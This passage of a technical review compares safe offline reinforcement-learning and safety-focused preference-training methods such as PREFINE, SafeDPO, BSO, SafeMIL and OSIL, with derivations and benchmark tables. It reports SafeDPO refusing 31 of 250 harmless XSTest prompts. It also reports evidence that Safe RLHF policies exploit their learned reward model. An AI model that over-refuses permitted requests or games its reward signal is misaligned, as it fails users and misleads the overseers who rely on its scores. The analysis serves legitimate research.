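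The paper's claim that PREFINE keeps expert-level performance is too strong. Reward fell by about a quarter on average and stayed at the reference policy's level on only one task, a four-legged robot with a speed limit. Some loss was probably unavoidable, since breaking a speed limit is an easy way to earn reward.

Verma and colleagues also write that PREFINE reduces catastrophic failures, but average costs cannot establish this. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) states this limit for its own DSRL results, which concern average cost per episode, not safety in every state.

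The behaviour cloning baseline looks unusually weak. On HalfCheetah, the safe trajectories had an average cost of 23, but the clone's normalised cost of 4.10 corresponds to about 141 per episode under DSRL's usual limits. When Liu and colleagues cloned all the safe trajectories for this task, the normalised cost was 0.54. On the swimming and Walker2d tasks, PREFINE's baseline had normalised costs of 4.83 and 3.21, much closer to Liu and colleagues' clone of all trajectories (4.72 and 3.88) than to their clone of safe ones (1.07 and 0.04). The baseline may be weak partly because it had only 100 trajectories.

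Seven of the 12 tasks also appear in Liu and colleagues' main results. On these, their policy cloned from safe trajectories had an average reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.58, compared with 0.59 and 0.39 for PREFINE. PREFINE still does better, and with fewer safe examples, but its lead is much smaller than its lead over the baseline in its own paper. Constrained Decision Transformer, which Verma and colleagues did not test, had a reward of 0.74 and a cost of 0.73 on the same tasks, though it was unsafe on two of them. The two papers may have used different cost limits, so these comparisons are approximate.

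It is also unclear what the PPL baseline was. Verma and colleagues first describe it as direct preference learning that starts from the reference policy and has no imitation term. They later describe it as a method that learns a reward model, as PPL does in Jang and colleagues' experiments. Under the first description, PPL would be almost the same as PREFINE without the imitation term. But removing that term from PREFINE lowered cost, whereas PPL had a higher cost than PREFINE on 11 of the 12 tasks.

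The paper is also inconsistent about SafeDICE. It describes SafeDICE as safe on 83 per cent of the SafetyGymnasium tasks and 60 per cent of the BulletSafetyGym tasks, but its results table gives six of seven (86 per cent) and four of five (80 per cent).

### Running time

On Walker2d, fine-tuning with PREFINE took about 1.5 hours, while SafeDICE and CPQ each took more than 10 hours with the same network sizes, batch size, number of training steps and hardware. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to PREFINE's single update per batch.

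PREFINE could plausibly take much less time to train than SafeDICE, because it trains one network during fine-tuning while SafeDICE trains a discriminator, a value function and a policy. But three small networks wouldn't obviously take seven times as long as one, so differences in the code may explain part of the gap. CPL's advantage over its two-stage baseline was much smaller. The 1.5 hours also cover only fine-tuning, which is a fair measure for someone who already has a policy, but anyone else must first train the reference policy. The exact times are uncertain because the paper names an A100 graphics card for all its experiments but a V100 for the timing test.

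### How fair the comparison with SafeDICE is

SafeDICE needs only a few trajectories labelled as bad and a large unlabelled collection. PREFINE cannot run on this data alone because it needs trajectories labelled as safe and a policy that already performs well.

In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the starting policy had an average reward of 0.87, and the 100 safe trajectories came from the highest reward levels among those under the cost limit. SafeDICE can't use either advantage because it learns its policy from scratch and doesn't take examples known to be good as input. Verma and colleagues say they adapted the datasets to make the test fair, but DSRL's wide range of costs also conflicts with SafeDICE's assumption that there are only two kinds of behaviour. Given these disadvantages, being safe on ten of 12 tasks is a respectable result for SafeDICE.

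The comparison therefore shows that PREFINE does better when someone has a strong policy and well-chosen examples. Testing whether its loss is responsible would require training the same reference policy further on the same 100 safe trajectories with only the imitation term. Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term but do not report removing the comparisons. In the Walker2d test, giving imitation less weight lowered cost, which suggests that the comparisons help lower it, but the test does not separate their effect from the effects of the starting policy and the selected data.

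Haroon and Fleming used controls that separate these factors better. They compared their selection of trajectories with selections of the same size made at random, by high reward, or by low reward, and they gave CPL the same preference data as their own method.

TraC would have been another useful baseline, because it also trains with policy ratios on sorted DSRL trajectories. Verma and colleagues say they left it out because it relabels data and makes new queries, but it does neither.

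### What avoiding the estimates establishes

Verma and colleagues emphasise that PREFINE learns no reward or cost model and does no distribution correction. This is true of the fine-tuning stage, where the policy ratio is enough to compute the loss. But in contrasting PREFINE with SafeDICE, they wrongly say that SafeDICE learns a cost model and uses nested or adversarial optimisation.

PREFINE's experiments still rely on recorded rewards to choose which trajectories the reference policy imitates, and on both rewards and costs to choose the 120 trajectories used for fine-tuning. The 20 unsafe trajectories, for example, come from the 100 worst by cost. Liu and colleagues' five tasks with speed limits have about 2,280 trajectories each (11,399 in total). Without recorded costs, people would have to judge a large share of these to find the same examples. The experiments therefore show that PREFINE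 can work without learned scores once somebody has chosen the examples, but not that 120 human judgements would be enough.

Verma and colleagues define the problem with a constraint on expected cost, but their loss, like those of other direct methods, does not include the constraint. The limit only affects how the trajectories are sorted, and two fixed weights, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, determine how far the policy moves. On the car-circling task, this produced a policy 23 per cent over the limit, and the training loss would not have revealed the violation.

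## SafeDPO and BSO: safety labels in language-model training, and the ratio that remains

PREFINE has to generate one action in each comparison because two recorded trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state. This problem doesn't arise with language models, because developers can collect several answers to the same prompt. SafeDPO and BSO, two direct methods from 2026, train language models on pairs of such answers with safety labels. BSO's developers also argue that this kind of training is a form of density-ratio estimation.

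### One prompt, one answer

In single-turn training, the prompts come from a fixed collection, and the model's answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. If $\rho(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$, a policy produces the pair $(x,y)$ with frequency $\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$. Dividing by the reference policy's frequency gives

$$\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

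If the reference policy generated the recorded answers, the stationary-distribution ratio equals the policy ratio, and anyone with both models can calculate it.

An answer is also a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), so we could treat every partial answer as a state. The ratio would still be easy to calculate, because a model can only reach a partial answer by writing its tokens in order. Suppose the trained model gives the first two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the reference policy gives them 0.25 and 0.8. Each pair multiplies to 0.2, so the two models reach this partial answer equally often. The ratio is harder to calculate for a car, because it can reach the same state by many routes, and other drivers partly determine which route it takes.

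### Setting a price on unsafe answers

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a policy's answers. For a fixed price $\lambda$ on cost, the derivation behind DPO gives the best policy as

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Plain DPO cannot learn this policy from helpfulness judgements, because they reflect $r$ rather than $r - \lambda c$. Three methods from 2024 solve this problem, and they differ in how much of Safe RLHF they keep.

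*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduced C-DPO, which keeps both the reward model and the cost model. The two models score every recorded answer, and C-DPO draws new preferences from the combined score $r - \lambda c$. It then runs DPO, estimates the new policy's average cost, adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats. This replaces reinforcement learning with several rounds of DPO. In an experiment with a cost limit of 0, C-DPO had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, compared with 0.39 and −11.64 for a Safe RLHF policy.

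Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the repeated rounds by finding the price before training. Their method, CAN, minimises a function that depends only on the reference policy's answers. Written with a cost and a cost limit $\kappa$, it is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - \kappa)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

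Suppose the reference policy gives a safe and an unsafe answer equal probability, and 80 per cent of people find the unsafe one more helpful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the unsafe answer's reward is higher by $\log 4$. Let $\beta$ be 1, give the unsafe answer a cost of 1 and the safe one a cost of 0, and limit the expected cost to 0.2. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the odds of the unsafe answer against the safe one are $4e^{-\lambda}$. The limit allows odds of at most 0.25, so the penalty must be at least $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. CAN calculates this minimum penalty from scored answers and then trains the language model once.

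SACPO needs no reward or cost model but has two training stages. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that the exponential in $\pi_\lambda$ splits into two factors, $e^{r/\beta}$ and $e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$. One can therefore train for helpfulness with DPO, use the result as the reference policy, and run DPO again on safety preferences with temperature $\beta/\lambda$. Someone still has to choose $\lambda$. A variant called P-SACPO runs the safety stage with a deliberately large $\lambda$, then averages the weights of the models from before and after that stage in different proportions.

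SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4. Wachi and colleagues' theory predicts that the order of the stages shouldn't matter. This was roughly true in their tests, but some settings gave noticeably different results. Replacing DPO with KTO in the safety stage made the results significantly worse, and Wachi and colleagues do not know why.

### SafeDPO's closed-form policy

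These three methods limit only the average cost, so many answers can be unsafe even when the average meets the limit. C-DPO's answers had an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. If this spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49 per cent of the answers were unsafe, meaning their cost was above zero.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the stricter condition that every answer must be safe. They replace the reward of an unsafe answer with minus infinity and leave the rewards of safe answers unchanged. The best policy is then

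$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe},\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}.\end{cases}$$

Under these rewards, a safe answer always beats an unsafe one, so the safety labels can correct the preferences without a cost model. SafeDPO prepares each pair in one of three ways:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
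- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them.
- If both answers are unsafe, SafeDPO drops the pair.

For example, labellers may find instructions for picking a neighbour's lock more helpful than a refusal. The swap makes the refusal the preferred answer. Let $s$ be 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and let $z_\theta$ be the difference between the scaled log policy ratios of $y^+$ and $y^-$ in DPO's loss. SafeDPO minimises $-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(z_\theta - m\,(s^- - s^+)\big)\right]$ over the prepared pairs. When the margin $m$ is zero, this is the DPO loss. A positive margin changes the loss only for mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe answer.

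Kim and colleagues prove that this training has the same optimal solution as the constrained problem, under two assumptions. Rewards must be bounded, and for every prompt the reference policy must give safe answers a total probability of at least some $\delta > 0$. They start with a finite penalty $C$ on unsafe answers and let it grow. To keep the total probability of unsafe answers below $\epsilon$, it is enough that

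$$C \ge r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

If rewards span a range of 10, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a penalty of 11.15 is enough. The assumption about safe answers is reasonable for a language model because it can nearly always refuse.

The equivalence is weaker in practice because it describes the best policy with unlimited comparisons. A real dataset contains no comparison for most unsafe answers, so the loss does not directly make them less likely. If all the recorded answers to a prompt are unsafe, SafeDPO drops them and learns nothing from that prompt. A language model also gives every answer some probability above zero. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports evidence that DPO teaches models to bypass harmful behaviour from earlier training without removing it, which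 helps explain why some prompts can still bring it out.

The margin leaves the optimum unchanged, because safe answers always win the mixed pairs and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but it affects how far training goes. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 10. With these values, the update weight of a mixed pair starts at 0.99995 instead of 0.5, and falls to 0.5 only when the odds of the safe answer against the unsafe one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. A margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

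### SafeDPO's results

Kim and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test entries. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a reward model and are scaled so that the starting model gets 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness alone gets 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

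| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless answers, cost model | Harmless answers, GPT-4 | XSTest: harmless answers | XSTest: refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness | 10.00 | 37.59% | 43.36% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 0.52 | 75.69% | 83.83% | 81.5% | 4% |
| DPO, unsafe winners removed | 9.08 | 49.75% | 58.65% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 88.97% | 96.62% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
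| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.60% | 96.12% | 86% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.46% | 94.11% | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.87% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave the most harmless answers by every measure. Removing the pairs with an unsafe winner was much less effective, because it discards pairs in which a safe answer should have won. SafeDPO also refused 31 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with eight for Safe RLHF, so some of its safety comes from refusing too often.

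Human judges saw a smaller difference. Five people assessed two answers to each of 100 questions. They judged 94.3 per cent of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9 per cent helpful, compared with 93.2 and 49.7 per cent for Safe RLHF. They judged 86.8 per cent of the starting model's answers helpful but only 43 per cent safe. The judges were told to count a refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, probably because GPT-4 tends to give harmful answers low helpfulness scores.

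The experiments also provide direct evidence that policies exploit learned reward models. In a supplementary test, Kim and colleagues scored Safe RLHF, SafeDPO, the starting model and the three DPO variants with a reward model very similar to the one Safe RLHF had trained against. On a scale from 0 to 10, Safe RLHF scored 10 and DPO trained on helpfulness scored 4.85, but DPO scored far higher than Safe RLHF under the independent reward model used in the table. A direct method has no separate reward model to exploit in this way, although its policy can still overfit the comparisons.

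SafeDPO trained in 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took 9.8 hours, including the time for its reward and cost models. Safe RLHF took longer mostly because it generates new answers throughout training.

Kim and colleagues also tested both versions of CAN. MoCAN, which uses reward and safety models, produced harmless answers at most 49.75 per cent of the time. PeCAN, which replaces those models with additional language models, reached 90.63 per cent, but its helpfulness was only 0.61.

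### The three-factor formula

*BSO* keeps the penalty on unsafe answers finite. The reward becomes $r(x,y) - C\,s(y)$, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*_C(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - C\,s(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Dividing the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt cancels the normalising factor. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the reward difference into preference odds. If $p$ is the probability that people find $y^+$ more helpful, $e^{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)} = p/(1-p)$, and therefore

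$$\frac{\pi^*_C(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*_C(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \cdot \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \cdot e^{-C(s^+ - s^-)/\beta}.$$

The three factors are the reference policy's odds, people's judgements of helpfulness and a correction for safety. Take the pair from the CAN example again, where the reference probabilities are equal, 80 per cent of people prefer the unsafe answer and $\beta = 1$. With a penalty of 3, the formula gives

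$$1 \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times e^{-3} = 0.20.$$

The unsafe answer ends up about one fifth as likely as the safe one. If these were the only two answers, the unsafe one would have a probability of 17 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without the penalty. A penalty below $\log 4 = 1.39$ would leave the unsafe answer more likely than the safe one.

### Training as ratio matching

To turn the formula into a loss, BSO's developers rearrange it so that human judgements are on one side and the policy is on the other:

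$$R_{\mathrm{data}} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad R_\theta = e^{-\left(z_\theta + C(s^+ - s^-)\right)}.$$

The policy is optimal when the two ratios are equal for every pair. In the example, $R_{\mathrm{data}}$ is 0.25. At the start of training $z_\theta = 0$, so $R_\theta = e^{-3} = 0.05$. $R_\theta$ reaches 0.25 when $z_\theta = -1.61$, which makes the unsafe answer 0.20 times as likely as the safe one.

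BSO measures the distance between the ratios with a Bregman divergence. For a convex function $h$, this is

$$h(R_{\mathrm{data}}) - h(R_\theta) - h'(R_\theta)\,(R_{\mathrm{data}} - R_\theta),$$

the gap at $R_{\mathrm{data}}$ between the function and its tangent at $R_\theta$. With $h(R) = (R-1)^2$, for example, it is the squared difference between the ratios. Nobody knows $R_{\mathrm{data}}$ for an individual pair. But multiplying it by $p$ gives $1-p$, so an average over preferences in the opposite direction can replace the term that contains it. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

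$$\mathbb{E}\left[h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta)\right].$$

SafeDPO's loss corresponds to $h(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[R\log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)\right]$, which is the function behind logistic regression. The first two terms of the loss then add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+R_\theta)$, and so does the third, which gives

$$\log(1+R_\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(z_\theta + C\,(s^+ - s^-)\big).$$

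This is SafeDPO's loss with a margin of $C$, so the margin can be read as the penalty for an unsafe answer. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, had already shown that plain DPO is a special case of ratio matching. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, similarly argue that RLHF and its alternatives estimate the divergence between safe or preferred answers and harmful or less-preferred ones.

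### What swapping the pairs changes

BSO matches SafeDPO less exactly than its developers claim. Their derivation uses the original preferences, but SafeDPO swaps and drops pairs first. After the swap, the safe answer is the winner in every mixed pair, so $R_{\mathrm{data}}$ is zero whenever the unsafe answer is the loser. In the example, the best policy then gives the unsafe answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $C$.

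One of Kim and colleagues' experiments shows how much this matters. They added SafeDPO's margin to DPO on the original helpfulness preferences, without swapping or dropping anything. The resulting loss is exactly BSO's logistic loss with $C$ equal to the margin. According to the three-factor formula, a margin of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$ divides the odds of an unsafe answer by $e^{100}$, so such answers should almost disappear. But the share of harmless answers rose only from 38.6 to 51.63 per cent, compared with 97.24 per cent for SafeDPO.

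This is probably because the dataset contains only one helpfulness judgement per pair. If the unsafe answer won, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z_\theta + 10)$, which is almost zero from the start, so the pair does almost nothing to make that answer less likely. In theory, judgements from people who prefer the safe answer in the same pair would do this, but the dataset doesn't include them. Swapping the pair so that the safe answer counts as the winner makes the unsafe answer less likely directly.

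BSO also swaps and drops pairs in practice, because a very large $C$ makes training numerically unstable. Its developers replace the logistic function with one that gives mixed pairs more influence. The update weight of a pair becomes

$$W(R_\theta) = \frac{R_\theta^{\,k+1} + R_\theta^{-k}}{4},$$

where $k$ is an amplification setting. A pair with equal safety labels starts with a weight of 0.5, as in DPO. But with the main settings of $C = 30$ and $k = 0.2$, a mixed pair starts with $R_\theta = e^{30}$ and a weight of about $10^{15}$. If the code follows this formula, a single mixed pair determines almost the whole update for its batch of 16. Gradient clipping limits the size of that update but does not restore the influence of the other pairs.

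### BSO's experiments

BSO's developers used the same dataset to train two small language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They report that BSO combined helpfulness and safety better than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both models, though its advantage was smaller on Llama. The language model DeepSeek-V4 also rated BSO the most helpful and most harmless method on Llama. The paper plots these scores without listing their values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Training on a single graphics card took about 20 minutes for Qwen and 45 for Llama.

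The developers tested penalties from 5 to 50 on the smaller model. Low penalties barely improved safety, and 30 gave the best balance, with slightly more harmless answers than SafeDPO. From 40 upwards, the share of harmless answers fell. They also tested amplification settings from 0 to 1. The best was 0.2, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0.

In theory, none of these settings should change the optimal policy once the pairs have been swapped, so the large differences must come from how training proceeds on finite data. BSO has no separate reward or cost model, but developers still need a way to measure safety when they choose its settings.

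### Whether the difference is only wording

In statistics, density-ratio estimation includes any method that fits a ratio between two distributions, and logistic regression is a standard one. SafeDPO and BSO estimate a density ratio in this sense, but they fit it through the policy's answer probabilities, so they don't need a separate estimator such as SafeDICE's discriminator. The same is true of DPO and of CPL's preference loss.

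For single answers, the policy ratio is also the stationary-distribution ratio, so training the policy estimates both. The phrase "without density-ratio estimation" is therefore mostly a difference in wording. The practical advantage is having only one network to train.

In multi-step tasks the two ratios differ. In the oncoming lane of the three-state road, the policy ratio is 1. A loss like BSO's could match that ratio perfectly without capturing the fivefold drop in visits to the lane, even though the expected cost depends on those visits.

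If the reference policy produced the data, one could avoid estimating visits by multiplying the policy ratios along each recorded trajectory. This weights whole trajectories correctly, but the products vary enormously. Suppose the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The average product is 1, but over 300 steps the average squared product is $1.04^{300}$, or about 129,000. Estimating the new policy's cost this way could take roughly 129,000 times as many trajectories as running the policy itself. The stationary-distribution ratio avoids these long products by combining all the routes that lead to a state.

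SafeDPO's equivalence proof also assumes that the model chooses every token of its answer, whereas a driver does not control everything that happens on a trip. Suppose one in ten attempts to overtake ends in a collision because of another driver, and people prefer overtaking to waiting when there is no collision. After SafeDPO's swap, overtaking wins nine comparisons in ten. With equal reference probabilities, $\beta = 1$ and no margin, the trained policy overtakes on 90 per cent of trips and collides on 9 per cent, while a policy that satisfied the strict constraint would never overtake.

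A language model faces the same problem when it runs commands or holds a long conversation, because it does not control the computer's output or the user's replies. The BSO paper acknowledges that its conclusions may not apply to open-ended interactive settings.

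## SafeMIL, OSIL and DexDICE: recent methods that still estimate a cost or a density ratio

A safety label on a car trip covers hundreds of actions, often only a few of which made the trip unsafe, whereas a label on a language model's answer usually covers a single decision. TraC lowers the probability of every recorded action in an unsafe trajectory, including the harmless ones. SafeMIL, OSIL and DexDICE still estimate a cost or a stationary-distribution ratio, partly to distinguish the harmful actions from the harmless ones. They also need far fewer judgements than PreSa, because most of their training data are unlabelled.

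### Finding the unsafe step with SafeMIL

Like SafeDICE, *SafeMIL* uses a few non-preferred demonstrations and a larger unlabelled collection. It learns a cost for each state-action pair through multiple-instance learning, a technique for data labelled in groups, called bags. A bag's label is positive if at least one item in it is positive.

In the simplest version for driving, the trip is the bag and its steps are the items, so a trip is unsafe if any of its steps is unsafe. Suppose a trip of braking, running a red light and parking is labelled "unsafe", and a trip of just braking and parking is labelled "safe". Braking and parking both occur in the safe trip, so running the red light must be the unsafe step, even though nobody labelled the individual steps.

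This reasoning doesn't apply directly to SafeMIL, because no trajectory in its data is labelled safe. SafeMIL groups trajectories into bags of $K$. Some bags contain only non-preferred demonstrations, and the others contain random trajectories from the unlabelled collection. If a share $p$ of that collection is preferred behaviour, an unlabelled bag contains at least one preferred trajectory with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.1$, this is 57 per cent for bags of 8 and almost 100 per cent for bags of 128, the size in the main experiments.

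The score of a bag is the average learned cost of its trajectories,

$$\mathrm{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\hat c$ is a network with outputs between 0 and 1. Training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(\mathrm{Score}(B^N) - \mathrm{Score}(B^U)\big)$, the Bradley-Terry loss for the judgement that the non-preferred bag $B^N$ is worse than the unlabelled bag $B^U$. The paper proves that this ordering is likely to be correct, but only if all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. In practice, the comparison is reliable mainly because the average over a large bag is close to the average over the whole collection.

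Suppose every marked trip has nine ordinary steps and one in which the car runs a red light, and half of the unlabelled trips are like this. The other half have ten ordinary steps. Without a discount, the difference between the average scores is

$$(9\,\hat c_{\text{ordinary}} + \hat c_{\text{red}}) - (9.5\,\hat c_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.5\,\hat c_{\text{red}}) = 0.5\,(\hat c_{\text{red}} - \hat c_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

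Training therefore pushes the cost of running a red light towards 1 and the cost of ordinary driving towards 0. With very large bags, the best cost function is 1 for steps that are more common in the marked data than in the unlabelled data, and 0 for steps that are less common. This cost function thresholds the same ratio that SafeDICE's discriminator estimates, but SafeMIL doesn't need to estimate the share of bad behaviour.

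A high cost means only that a step is typical of the marked trips. If reckless drivers in the data also tend to drive at night, harmless steps at night get a high cost too.

SafeMIL then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data, weighting each trajectory by $e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta}$, where $\hat C(\tau)$ is its total learned cost. With $\beta = 0.5$, as in the experiments, a trip through a red light has a weight of 0.14 and a safe trip has a weight of 1. SafeMIL can also weight each step separately by $1-\hat c(s,a)$. The red-light step then has a weight of 0, but the policy still learns from the other nine steps of that trip, which a loss with one label per trajectory does not allow.

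### SafeMIL's results

The experiments used six DSRL tasks, each with 50 marked and 200 unlabelled trajectories. The table gives the average cost per episode minus that of COptiDICE, which had access to the true rewards and costs. PPL is the baseline from the SafeDICE experiments that ranks every unlabelled trajectory above every marked one.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | PPL | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
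|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 14.72 | 9.28 | 6.91 | 1.19 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.79 | 60.43 | 142.58 | 10.16 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.51 | 25.68 | 40.96 | 0.86 |
| Point robot, circling | 83.38 | 4.83 | 65.36 | 39.18 |
| Point robot, goals | 10.33 | 10.97 | 11.08 | 5.61 |
| Point robot, buttons | −10.69 | −15.14 | −11.07 | −10.26 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks, usually with little loss of reward. PPL was much safer on the circling task, and SafeMIL had the highest cost on the button task, although the differences there were small.

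The paper's claim that SafeMIL is 3.7 times better than the best baseline is hard to interpret because it is a ratio of differences from COptiDICE's cost. On the ant task, the two costs exceed COptiDICE's by 25.68 and 0.86, a ratio of 30. If COptiDICE's cost were 20, the costs themselves would be 45.68 and 20.86, a ratio of only 2.2. The tables also don't show whether the policies met a cost limit. COptiDICE often exceeds its limit on DSRL, so a policy with a similar cost may still be unsafe.

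These results help explain why SafeDICE did poorly in the OSIL experiments, which combined intermediate behaviour with unusual training settings. *SafeMIL* uses the same learning rate and gradient penalty for SafeDICE, but its unlabelled data come only from the top and bottom 25 per cent by cost. On Walker2d, the two groups had average costs of 325 and 12. The assumption of two kinds of behaviour therefore held, yet SafeDICE clearly beat plain cloning only on the circling task. Intermediate behaviour can't explain these weak results, so the settings are probably much of the reason.

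There is less evidence for SafeMIL's distinctive parts. Larger bags lowered the cost on the swimming task, but bags of 1 and 8 were marginally safer on the goal task. With one trajectory per bag, SafeMIL's loss is almost the same as PPL's, so its advantage over PPL on the goal task must come from something else, perhaps the limited range of the cost or its trajectory weighting. Weighting single steps instead of whole trajectories was marginally better on the swimming task and marginally worse on the goal task, so locating the unsafe step did not clearly improve the policy on either.

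### From an unsafe step to the decision behind it

Like SafeDICE, SafeMIL can discard recordings that show how to recover from danger. If all the marked trips on the three-state road are overtaking trips, SafeMIL cannot distinguish the decision to overtake from the return to the correct lane, so it gives both steps a high cost.

OSIL, by the same three researchers, clones every unlabelled action with equal weight and adds a penalty for predicted future cost. Its cost model is trained on comparisons between single segments to give the marked segment the higher total cost. The model's encoder turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers, and a second loss makes these lists similar for pairs from the same segment.

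OSIL then trains a cost critic, $Q_c(s,a)$, which predicts the discounted total of learned costs from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. On the three-state road, suppose the learned cost is 1 for overtaking and for returning, and 0 for everything else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the critic predicts a total of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for overtaking and 0 for waiting. The penalty moves the policy towards waiting, while cloning still trains it to return if it reaches the oncoming lane.

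Burnwal and colleagues define the problem as

$$\min_\pi\ -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D^U}\left[\log\pi(a \mid s)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\left[Q_c(s,\pi(s))\right] \le b,$$

where $D^U$ is the unlabelled data and $b$ is a limit on the learned cost. Imitation replaces reward here because OSIL assumes that all the unlabelled trajectories earned high rewards. To justify this, they prove that a policy close to the recorded behaviour cannot lose much reward:

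$$J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_U,\pi)}.$$

$J_r$ is the expected discounted reward, $\pi_U$ is the policy behind the unlabelled data, $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage or disadvantage of any action under the new policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and a maximum divergence of 0.01, the loss of reward is at most 20. However, cloning controls only the average divergence over recorded states, so the bound doesn't cover the trained policy.

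The loss that OSIL actually minimises is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(a \mid s)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s,\pi(s))\right], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\bar\alpha}{\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\big(Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big)\right]},$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is a fixed setting. If the policy's actions always have a predicted cost 1 higher than the recorded actions, $\alpha$ rises to $2.7\bar\alpha$. If their predicted cost is 1 lower, it falls to $0.37\bar\alpha$. The limit $b$ appears in neither formula, so the penalty responds to the recorded behaviour and has no particular cost limit as its target.

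The critic can estimate the value of actions that are not in the dataset, including their later consequences. A direct loss on labelled trajectories has no term for either. But errors in the learned cost and in the critic can both affect the policy, as in an offline version of Safe RLHF.

### OSIL's results

On the same six tasks, Burnwal and colleagues report an average cost nearly 2.8 times lower than the best baseline's. Their cost scale sets 0 at the cost of Constrained Decision Transformer with true rewards and costs, and 1 at the highest possible cost, so the ratio depends partly on the reference chosen. OSIL remained ahead of the baselines on the circling task when they reduced the number of marked trajectories from 50 to 5, though its performance gradually declined. It also stayed ahead when they replaced 20 per cent of the marked trajectories with random unlabelled ones.

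Burnwal and colleagues tested the learned cost by training OSIL with the true costs instead. On the three tasks with speed limits, the results were nearly identical. On the goal and button tasks, the learned cost gave low-cost policies that earned less reward. The true costs worked better on the circling task, even though the learned cost predicted the total costs of its trajectories well. Accurate totals evidently aren't enough, possibly because the model assigns the cost to the wrong steps. Burnwal and colleagues compared predicted and true costs only for whole trajectories, so they did not directly test whether the model finds the unsafe steps.

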